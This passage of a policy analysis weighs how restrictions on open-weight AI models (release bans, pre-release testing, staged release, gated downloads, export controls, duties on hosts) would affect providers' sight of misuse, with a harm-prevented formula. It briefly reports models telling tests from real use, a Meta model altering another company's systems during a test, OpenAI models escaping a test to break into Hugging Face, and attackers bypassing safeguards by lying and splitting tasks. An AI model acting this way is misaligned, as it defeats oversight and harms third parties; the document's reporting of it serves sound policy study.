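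Under the framework, developers should also use whatever feedback channels exist to monitor the effects even of models considered safe enough for full release. This is realistic for a flaw that annoys thousands of users, because they will complain, but someone who gets good instructions for a weapon has no reason to send feedback.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it covers all knowledge of use. After publishing its weights, Alibaba can still learn roughly how popular Qwen is, what many people build with it, and some of the ways people abuse it. Much of this information comes late and from others, but hosted providers' usage studies are limited too, since they describe broad patterns and leave out rare requests. The premise is close to true for individual cases of misuse. If a hosting company runs the model, it may notice the misuse, but the developer will hear of it only if somebody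 tells them. If the model runs on a private machine, usually nobody notices until the user makes a mistake, an accomplice talks, or the harm comes to light.

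## Checking which restrictions would give providers sight of use

According to premise 4, a restriction would either restore providers' knowledge of how people use a model or prevent the uses they cannot see. Few rules can restore that knowledge. A provider learns what someone typed only if the text passes through its own servers or whoever runs the model hands over a record. A restriction therefore helps providers see use only if it moves people onto a service that keeps records or requires someone to collect and share information. A rule that only keeps people from getting a model may prevent harm, but it gives no one information about how people use AI.

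### Banning release above a threshold

The most direct restriction would ban developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain capability level. A developer could still offer such a model on its own servers. Customers such as the tutoring firm would have to use that service, where the provider could see their requests.

This works only for developers that can offer a service. Moonshot already sells access to its models, but a university laboratory may not have the servers or staff to do so. It would probably keep the model to itself, so there would be no outside use to observe. Some customers would also switch to an open-weight model just below the threshold, where no provider could see how they used it.

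Setting the threshold is also hard, because regulators like quantities they can count, such as parameters or training operations, and these can miss the abilities that worry them. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to its model card, the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial run on huge amounts of text. A limit on the number of parameters would have treated the two models alike, yet GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn real software flaws into working attacks, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.AI writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

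A threshold based on test results would handle that case better. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because users can remove the safeguards and train the model further. They would judge an open model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get it to do. A company might then be free to sell access to a model whose weights it could not lawfully publish.

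A national ban on open-weight frontier models would miss some serious harms, because people could still use smaller models and foreign ones. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied restrictions in a 2024 report on open weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* notes that people make sexual abuse images of children with open models of well under 10 billion parameters, the minimum size in the official definition that the agency used. It also warns that the risks would persist if other countries able to develop dual-use foundation models did not adopt similar limits.

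### Testing before release

Amodei's July 2026 statement for Anthropic proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He supports industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He wants the tests to determine whether open weights add danger and whether developers can reduce it, rather than have lawmakers assume the answer.

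Testing shows what a model can do. If testers find that a model gives useful advice on making a virus more transmissible, its developer still won't know whether anyone has asked for that advice. Testing is therefore a substitute for visibility, in which the developer tries to learn before release what it won't be able to observe afterwards.

Tests of an open-weight model have to cover more than the version the developer plans to publish. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models, for example by retraining them for harmful purposes, because a determined user may be able to extract more than ordinary tests reveal. They also warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result may be misleading.

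MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model. During a security test, an outside vendor mistakenly gave the model internet access, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thinks that is no reason to excuse it from testing. Critics answer that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards in minutes. He replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. A better answer is that testers can strip out the safeguards themselves and assess the model without them.

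The American government has chosen a much weaker form of testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which companies share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through the rules with companies in a closed meeting on August 4. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the rules cover closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but do not clearly define either. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access, and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Those logs cover only staff use before release, so they would not help anyone learn how customers use the model afterwards.

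The programme leaves out open models, and its rules state that nothing in them restricts such models after release. Officials told American companies that the exemption included their Chinese competitors' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it depends on developers' cooperation. American models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama are also exempt. A company could therefore avoid a month's review by publishing its weights, the form of release that leaves everyone knowing least about how a model is later used.

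On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked for a law making tests permanent for the most advanced American models. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* quotes their complaint that American systems face "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese ones look cheaper and easier to get. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) covered reports that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its testing after all. Outsiders could not check these reports against the rules, which the government had still not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

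Developers in other countries can escape any national testing rule. Amodei accepts this and says that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because China would also be at risk from them.

### Staged release and GLM-5.3

Under a staged release, the developer sees how a first group of users behaves before deciding whether to let in more. Z.AI tried a short version with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, and said it would delay the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.AI tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company then offered it more widely as a hosted service. *GLM-5.3*, from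 the Italian technology site noze, dates the publication of the weights to August 25, three days early.

eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, who believes that no Chinese lab had previously justified a delay in publishing weights on safety grounds. Wagner works for Concordia AI, which wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so he is not a neutral observer.

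The delay let Z.AI see some use of the model, but only by partners it had chosen because it trusted them. They were the people least likely to show it how a criminal would use the model. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign of September 2025 after detecting the activity. Z.AI had less than two weeks to both detect and investigate any misuse, and a patient attacker could wait until the weights were released.

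The delay may have helped defenders more than it helped Z.AI learn about its users. The company says its GLM models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. If maintainers fix those flaws before attackers get the same model, the projects are safer, whether or not anyone monitors the attackers.

Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. By September 2, people had downloaded the main version 94,403 times, according to noze, and the model card later listed 37 compressed copies and three versions that others had trained further. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have a standing requirement that organisations register before using their models that are best at hacking. A provider with such a rule can see how its models are used for as long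 as it keeps the weights private.

Tse and colleagues make staged release part of a system of three zones:

- **Green:** The risks are broadly acceptable even if other people alter the model, and the developer can publish the weights with documentation and basic monitoring of feedback.
- **Yellow:** The risks are tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further precautions. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, limit it to particular uses, or host it while deciding about the weights.
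- **Red:** The model crosses a defined line in an area such as biological threats or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends its release until a new evaluation.

Most of the yellow options let providers see how a model is used, but Tse and colleagues concede that many of these controls become obsolete once the weights are public. A developer can't justify publishing a yellow model merely because two weeks have passed, unless something else has changed, such as the strength of the safeguards or society's ability to cope with the risk. Under the framework, the same model can be acceptable in a society with good defences and unacceptable in one without them, so patching software flaws before publication could in principle move a model from yellow to green.

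The framework does not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone and leaves developers to apply the zones themselves. A competitor with looser standards could publish a similar model while Z.AI waited. NTIA considered a mandatory version, in which the law would require developers to widen access in steps while evaluating the effects. That would give providers more time to watch use, but they would still lose sight of it if they eventually published the weights.

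### Gated downloads and identity checks

A developer can also require people to give their name, organisation and intended use, which the repository checks before it unlocks the weights for download. Tse and colleagues include controlled downloads for approved users among the options that keep many benefits of openness without the full risk.

The provider could then tell people who had downloaded the model about a flaw, and the police could ask the provider for their names after an attack. But the provider would not see any prompts or answers.

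One careless or dishonest recipient can defeat gated access by sharing the files. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly. False identities are also a bigger problem for gated downloads than for hosted services. If someone opens a Claude account under a false name, Anthropic may still notice odd behaviour and close the account, but a repository's operator checks a person once and can't see how they use the model after downloading it.

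Cryptography might let providers control access to a model even after it has been downloaded. Tse and colleagues describe early research in which the developer encrypts the weights, so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step on the user's graphics processor. If every authorisation went through the provider, it could learn when each copy ran and refuse permission to run it again, but it would not necessarily see any prompts. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model, and few people would call a model restricted in this way open.

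Researchers are also trying to train models so that certain dangerous abilities are in separate modules. A developer could publish the general model and keep, say, the virology module on its own servers for verified users. It would then see the requests that worried it most without monitoring everyone else's use. Amodei cites Anthropic and AE Studio's research on such training as a promising way to make open models safer. Tse and colleagues note that demonstrations so far have been small.

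### Barring domestic firms from foreign models

If the United States barred its firms from using Kimi K3, a firm running the model on its own computers would have to switch models. If it moved to a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic, that company would see its requests. If it downloaded an American open-weight model, no provider would see them. Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, would see no more than before in either case, and would see less if the firm had also been paying for its hosted service.

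A ban of this kind would affect a lot of ordinary business. In November 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives reported on their investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from their report showing that 60% of the token requests from America on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such figures may drastically understate the total. Cost was a major reason for choosing Chinese models, as American ones can cost up to 30 times more per token through an interface.

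A ban would reach these users most easily, and Amodei objected that they are not the ones planning attacks. Even among legitimate firms, a ban would be hard to enforce. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a business that buys such a product may not know which weights it uses.

The House committees got their information by asking companies, and Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere responded with written answers, documents and briefings. DoorDash, for instance, explained that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the model files. Lawmakers can learn from such an inquiry which companies use a model and how, but they have to know whom to ask and would learn little from a criminal.

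The administration has discussed making such disclosure routine. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026, cites three people who described a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to do so. The aim was to discourage companies from relying on these models without restricting them, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. If it worked, the public would learn which firms use which models, while a ban would give firms a reason to hide their use, but neither measure would show what anyone typed.

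### Export controls on weights

An export control requires a company to get a licence before sending a controlled item to a foreigner. An export control on open weights comes close to a ban on publication, because anyone in the world can download files from a public site.

The United States has tried something similar with hosted models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

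The episode shows that a hosted provider may lack the fact a government cares about. Anthropic had accounts, billing details and often the text of conversations, but these do not establish the citizenship of everyone who uses an app. A rule like this pushes hosted providers towards stricter identity checks, which would give them more information about their users. The publisher of open weights could not comply, because it has no continuing connection with the people who run its model.

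China proposed controls of its own in October 2026. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including large models trained on important Chinese data and models that meet technical criteria. The criteria include 10^26 training operations, at least two trillion parameters, and a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3 is below it, with about 753 billion, but its ranking might still bring it under the controls.

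China's Ministry of Commerce said that the restrictions would not cover access to certain AI services through interfaces, websites and apps. If licences for weights were hard to get, foreign firms that wanted the strongest Chinese models would have to use them as hosted services. Moonshot and Alibaba would then see far more of how foreigners use their models. This restriction could do more than any other under discussion to restore the view of use that providers lose by publishing weights, though the draft is about controlling technology.

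But the draft may not have that effect. The ministry promised to clear open-source technologies immediately when a company files for permission. The government would then have a record of releases, and foreigners could keep downloading the models. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what the promise would mean in practice, and that the rules could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. The consultation was due to end on November 15, 2026, and the final rules may differ.

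Amodei would rather control chip exports. He argues that without American chips, China cannot train more powerful models than the United States has, which also limits what Chinese companies can publish. Export controls might prevent some unseen use, but they would not make any use visible to providers.

### Duties on hosting and computing companies

A provider stops handling requests once it publishes a model's weights, so a government could instead place duties on the companies that handle them next. According to Tse and colleagues, identity checks and usage monitoring could then be applied mainly through the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them. These companies see very different information, so a single duty would not suit them all.

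A repository such as Hugging Face sees uploads and downloads. The law could require it to verify the accounts that download certain models, remove versions made for abuse, or refuse to host models that failed a test. The law could also require a company that runs models for its customers to monitor their requests, much as OpenAI does. It could make a cloud company that rents out bare machines verify its customers' identities, but monitoring what they do would mean inspecting their software, which would be very intrusive.

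Chan and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) offers a way to think about such duties. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, and defines visibility as information about who uses them, where, why and how. The paper assesses three measures: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring of their activity, and logs of what they did. It considers how each would work when one company runs everything and when many people run their own agents, and it includes hardware and software suppliers among those who could help.

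For an open-weight model, the identifier could be a label that an agent attaches when it contacts a bank or a booking site, so that the service knows it is dealing with an AI and who is responsible for it. A company hosting the model could flag an agent that started scanning other people's networks, and keep a log that would help the police reconstruct any attack. Outside services are useful here because even an agent on a private machine has to contact them to act in the world. But a bank can demand a label only from agents that identify themselves as AI, and if someone asks a local model for instructions and carries them out himself, the model contacts no outside service.

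These duties would let the host see how models are used. The provider would learn something only if the host also had to share what it found. In the LAMEHUG case, a duty to monitor might have led Hugging Face to detect the attack earlier. If Hugging Face had also had to tell Alibaba, the model's developer, Alibaba could have checked whether its next model should refuse such requests. A short report would be enough, since the developer does not need the victims' names or the full logs for this.

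Developers can arrange some sight of use themselves through licence terms. GLM-5.3's licence requires any company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $10 billion, counting its affiliates, to pass a Z.AI security review before using it commercially. Z.AI decides what the review covers and could ask how the largest hosts watch for misuse, but the clause does not require them to report anything afterwards. It also exempts companies that only pass requests on to a host, and the revenue threshold excludes most hosting firms. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an MIT licence with no such condition, and it had been downloaded almost five times as often as GLM-5.3 by September 2.

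Duties on hosts leave gaps because people can run models on private machines or through hosting companies abroad. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach foreign facilities and customers. He proposes cooperation with China, backed by a rule barring models from the American market unless their makers follow American safety procedures. That rule would give a Chinese developer with American customers a reason to comply, but it would not give one to a small host that does business elsewhere.

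### Watching the field without restricting it

In 2024, NTIA compared three policies: restricting access to model weights, building the government's capacity to monitor open and closed models, and leaving the field alone or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring, under which the government would collect test results and information from developers, platforms and independent auditors, follow economic and social indicators, and prepare to act if it found an unacceptable risk.

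This monitoring would show officials what is happening across the field, but not what individual users do. They might learn that a new open-weight model can find software flaws, or that image generators are causing more abuse, without knowing who ran either. NTIA thought this would allow a more targeted response and preserve the benefits of open release in the meantime. It also listed drawbacks, including heavy public spending, burdens on small companies, and forced disclosures that could expose trade secrets. If monitoring revealed that a published model was dangerous, the government could restrict the next one but could not undo the release.

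American policy since then has followed NTIA's advice against restriction more closely than its advice to monitor. The testing programme of August 2026 left out open models, so at that point it gave the government no information about the models NTIA's report covered. In November, a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support for" open-weight models, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. Officials had considered penalties for Chinese developers but had not imposed any.

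Six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, which publish open weights, have also signed a voluntary accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. They also promised controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could learn a good deal about how a company's models behave, but much less about what people do with a downloaded copy.

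### Weights already in circulation

None of these restrictions can recall weights that a developer has already published, because copies run without the provider and remain after the official page is deleted. If the United States or China banned publication tomorrow, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would still run on the computers that hold them.

Most of the rules under discussion are not meant to show providers how their models are used. The White House framework states that it does not limit open models after release, and China's draft reportedly exempts weights that are already public. Under the framework of Tse and colleagues, if a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting platforms and others have to respond, because the developer can no longer act alone.

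MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. He answers that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws. Making a dangerous model harder to find could well reduce the number of people who use it, but the remaining users would be harder to see.

Duties on hosting companies are a partial exception. A law could require hosts to log requests to every model they run, including those published years ago. This would cover an old Llama model used through a host, but not the same model run on a laptop.

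| Restriction | Who gains sight of use | Main leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release above a threshold | The provider, if it hosts the model instead | Models below the threshold or from other countries |
| Mandatory testing before release | Nobody; testers learn what the model can do | Developers outside the testing country |
| Staged release | The provider, until it publishes the weights | Publication, after which the provider sees no more than before |
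| Gated downloads with identity checks | Nobody; the provider or repository learns who took the files | A recipient who passes on a copy |
| Barring domestic firms from foreign models | Other hosted providers, if firms switch to them | Firms that switch to another open model; anyone who ignores the ban |
| Export controls on weights | The provider, if foreigners move to its hosted service | Quick clearance for open models; copies already abroad |
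| Duties on companies that run models | The host; the provider only if the host must share | Private machines and foreign hosts |
| Duties on companies that rent out computers | Nobody; the company learns who rents the machines | Privately owned hardware and foreign suppliers |

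## Estimating how much harm a restriction would prevent

A restriction that gives providers no information about how their models are used can still satisfy premise 4 if it prevents harm that nobody would have foreseen. How much harm it prevents depends on how much more harm people could do with the model than without it, and on what they do when they can't get the model.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. A model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little if the same facts are on Wikipedia. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a six-step assessment. One of their examples is software that turns photographs of real people into sexual images:

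1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals and online groups make these images of people they know and of public figures.
2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** People have long used Photoshop for this, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 such images of women.
3. **List the existing defences.** Social networks can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across platforms.
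4. **Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.** Users can train an open model to depict one particular person, and people without technical skill can then use it. Several such cases have done clear harm.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the addition.** Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Cracking down on versions made for abuse is.
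6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** People will go on misusing models that are already out, and abuse can move to small or encrypted platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here. They conclude the opposite about software that searches for security flaws. Attackers had such tools long before language models, defenders can use the new ones too, and in February 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model this way. But they assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence, and that assumption looks less safe after the cyber results of 2026.

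They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies may still be right, but they do not by themselves show that open models add to the risk. The assessment does not settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The estimate of how much harm a restriction would prevent depends heavily on what open release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow a comparison with the world as it is or with a hosted release of the same model. The hosted release suits the visibility argument better, but the comparison has to reflect how hosted services actually perform, including the misuse they miss.

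### Small increases over many releases

Tse and colleagues warn that releases may together add a lot of risk even if each adds little. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 3%, the risk after the tenth would be 34% higher than before the first. A developer that compared each new model only with the previous month's best open model could approve all ten.

Tse and colleagues' own advice is vulnerable to a similar problem. They recommend lighter measures for releases well below the frontier, but the frontier moves. A model that needed the strictest review in April might need only a light one by December, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal. They suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. It would also help to compare each new model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rivals.

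The objection is a good reason to distrust a series of small estimates. It is a weaker reason to block any one release, because if other developers publish the other nine models, blocking the tenth prevents only the small amount of harm that model would add. The objection mostly supports rules that bind many developers at once.

### A formula for the harm prevented

Suppose that a government restricts a model, and that people would otherwise have used it to do 100 units of harm beyond what they could do without AI. Some of these would-be misusers, a share r, move to another unmonitored model or get an illicit copy of the same one. A share a gives up, which includes going back to a search engine. The rest, m, use a monitored service, which stops a fraction d of them. The three shares add up to 1, and:

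**share of harm prevented = a + m × d**

Only m × d comes from visibility, and even that is a generous estimate, because a filter that blocks a request works whether or not anyone at the company learns who sent it. d counts only the people the service stops, so the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whom OpenAI noticed but did not stop, would not count towards it.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. In this example, the restriction does 10 units of damage in total, including damage to competition and research.

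| | 60% switch | 90% switch | 90% switch, perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, move to another unmonitored model | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a, give up | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| m, use a monitored service | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| d, fraction the service stops | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Units prevented because people give up | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Units prevented through visibility | 15 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total prevented | 25 | 7.5 | 10 |
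| Total minus a cost of 10 | 15 | −2.5 | 0 |

If 60% of misusers switch, the restriction does more good than harm, and visibility alone would justify it. If 90% switch, it does more harm than good, and would only break even if the provider caught every misuser. However good the monitoring is, a restriction can't prevent more than 1 − r of the harm, where r is the share of misusers who switch. Defenders of a restriction should therefore usually focus on r before d, the share of misusers the provider catches.

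The formula treats all misusers as equally harmful, which they are not. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) argues that withholding weights makes misuse harder for less capable attackers but does very little against anyone who can train or steal a model. Suppose 99 amateurs would do a total of 20 units of harm and one organised group would do 80. If a restriction stopped 70% of the amateurs while the group switched models, it would stop about 70% of the people but prevent only 14 of the 100 units of harm. The shares in the formula therefore have to be shares of harm rather than of people, and the most dangerous people probably have the highest r.

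### How good the substitutes are

Nobody can observe r directly, but people are more likely to switch if a comparable model is easy to find. The usual measure is how far open models lag behind hosted ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

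For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best-documented estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. It was published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. AISI gave each model 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models of February. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

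AISI concludes that open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did little to get the best out of them. A run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

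Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the newer GLM-5.3 and a different test, Epoch AI's cyber index, so its figure does not show that the gap has widened again. A lag measured in months can also sound smaller than it is. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber at release, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning known software flaws into working attacks.

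These lags measure how long an open model takes to reach a level that hosted models have already reached. They don't measure how good the next model is for someone who loses access to one open model, which depends on the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers a comparison by the Israeli firm A Security, which built web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, level with or ahead of five hosted models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A ban on either open model would have left attackers with the other, so r would be high.

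Fewer models match GLM-5.3 at building complete attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build them by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Z.AI's own test results also show a large improvement over GLM-5.2. If Z.AI had withheld the weights, many attackers who wanted this ability would have had to use something less capable.

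Chinese companies supply most of the substitutes, and that supply may be shrinking. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had cut the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), since October 16 Chinese exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance while the government finishes its rules.

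According to *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026), American companies urged policymakers in a July letter not to drive more users to Chinese systems. The companies, which have an interest in the outcome, were in effect predicting a high r. The prediction holds only while China keeps publishing strong models. If China stops, an American restriction on future models would prevent more harm than it would have in July.

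### What nobody seems to have measured

No one appears to have published an estimate of r, a or m for any model. The known cases show only that none of the three can safely be ignored. The group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025 used Claude, although it could have run an open model without being monitored. The operator of the biology platform came back to Claude within days of a ban. Some capable people evidently accept monitoring in return for a better model, so m is above zero even for them. But r concerns people who chose an open model from the start, and Anthropic's records don't include them.

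Fasano and colleagues partly measured something close to d. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Taken alone, this would put d near 1. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and real attackers had already got round Claude's safeguards by lying about their work and splitting it into small jobs. The results probably apply fairly well to amateurs but poorly to professionals.

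Researchers could learn about r from Alibaba's decision to withhold its latest weights. They already collect malware that calls AI models, and they can count new "uncensored" models on public sites. Over the next year they could check whether people who had relied on Qwen move to GLM or DeepSeek, or stay with an old Qwen model. This method would miss anyone who leaves no trace, and people lose little by staying with an old model that is good enough, but it would still be better than a guess.

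### The size of the harm

The formula gives the share of harm that a restriction would prevent, so the restriction's value also depends on the total harm. For cyberattacks, there is now evidence of real damage, though not of its size. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. They do not give the number of victims or the losses. They also do not establish whether the hackers could have managed with other tools, which marginal risk depends on.

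Other reports do not identify the model used. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack. If the attackers used a hosted model, restricting open weights would not have prevented these attacks. Mishcon de Reya points out that OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from an internal test.

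The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that language models did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for an attack than the internet did. Information may also not be the main obstacle. The models in those studies were far weaker than today's, so the findings are weak evidence about the risk in 2026. Anthropic's five biology cases are recent, but they involve a hosted model, and in most of them the company could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, is well placed to forecast what models will be able to do. He said in November that their biological ability would "soon" reach the point where it could do harm, but this is a prediction rather than a measurement.

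With so little evidence, the estimate depends on the probability one assigns to a disaster. Suppose that an open model creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, and a restriction that prevented 7.5% of the harm would prevent 75 of them. If the chance is one in a million, the same restriction would prevent fewer than one. People who agree on the death toll and the 7.5% can therefore still disagree by a factor of 100 about how many deaths the restriction would prevent.

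AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", a claim that is hard to defend after the cyber results of 2026. It also demanded good evidence before any restriction, which is a judgment about who should bear the burden of proof. That judgment is much harder to defend when a possible harm is a pandemic, because proof might come only once one has started.

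New restrictions would do least to reduce the harm with the clearest evidence, sexual images of real people. These images have many known victims, and open models plainly add to the problem. But the tools for making them already run on ordinary phones and laptops, so r is close to 1 for any rule about future weights.

### A model with no open equivalent

The formula favours restriction most when misusers have no alternatives. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that, unlike AISI's earlier ones, had no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

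AISI switched the models' safeguards off, which is roughly what a hostile user would do with downloaded weights. But the test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network had no human defenders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Suppose a company planned to publish the weights of a model this capable, and no open model came close. Many attackers would then have nothing to switch to. With the invented values r = 0.2, a = 0.4, m = 0.4 and d = 0.5, a restriction would prevent 60 of 100 units of harm. Visibility would account for 20 of those, and keeping the model away from people would account for the other 40.

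The benefit would also fade. If open models caught up after six months and r rose to 0.9, the restriction would prevent only 7.5 units in every 100 from then on, and about 34 in every 100 over the first year as a whole. Mishcon de Reya similarly argues, without estimating the effect, that closed weights "may buy time" but do not change the long-term outcome.

Extra time can be very valuable if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models spread. Later models cannot exploit the flaws that defenders repair in that window, and the formula leaves out this benefit. However, the 10,000 figure counts flaws found, not flaws repaired.

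A government can gain these benefits only if it has power over the company that would publish, and that company is more likely to be a developer such as Z.AI than OpenAI or Anthropic. For the American and British governments, r would therefore be high again unless China agreed to a similar rule.

### A ban on business use of foreign models

A rule that barred American companies from using Chinese open models would prevent very little misuse. Amodei objects that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, which implies that r is close to 1. A ransomware gang would not need a substitute, because it could keep using the model it has. As of October 2026, the US government had not imposed such a rule. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

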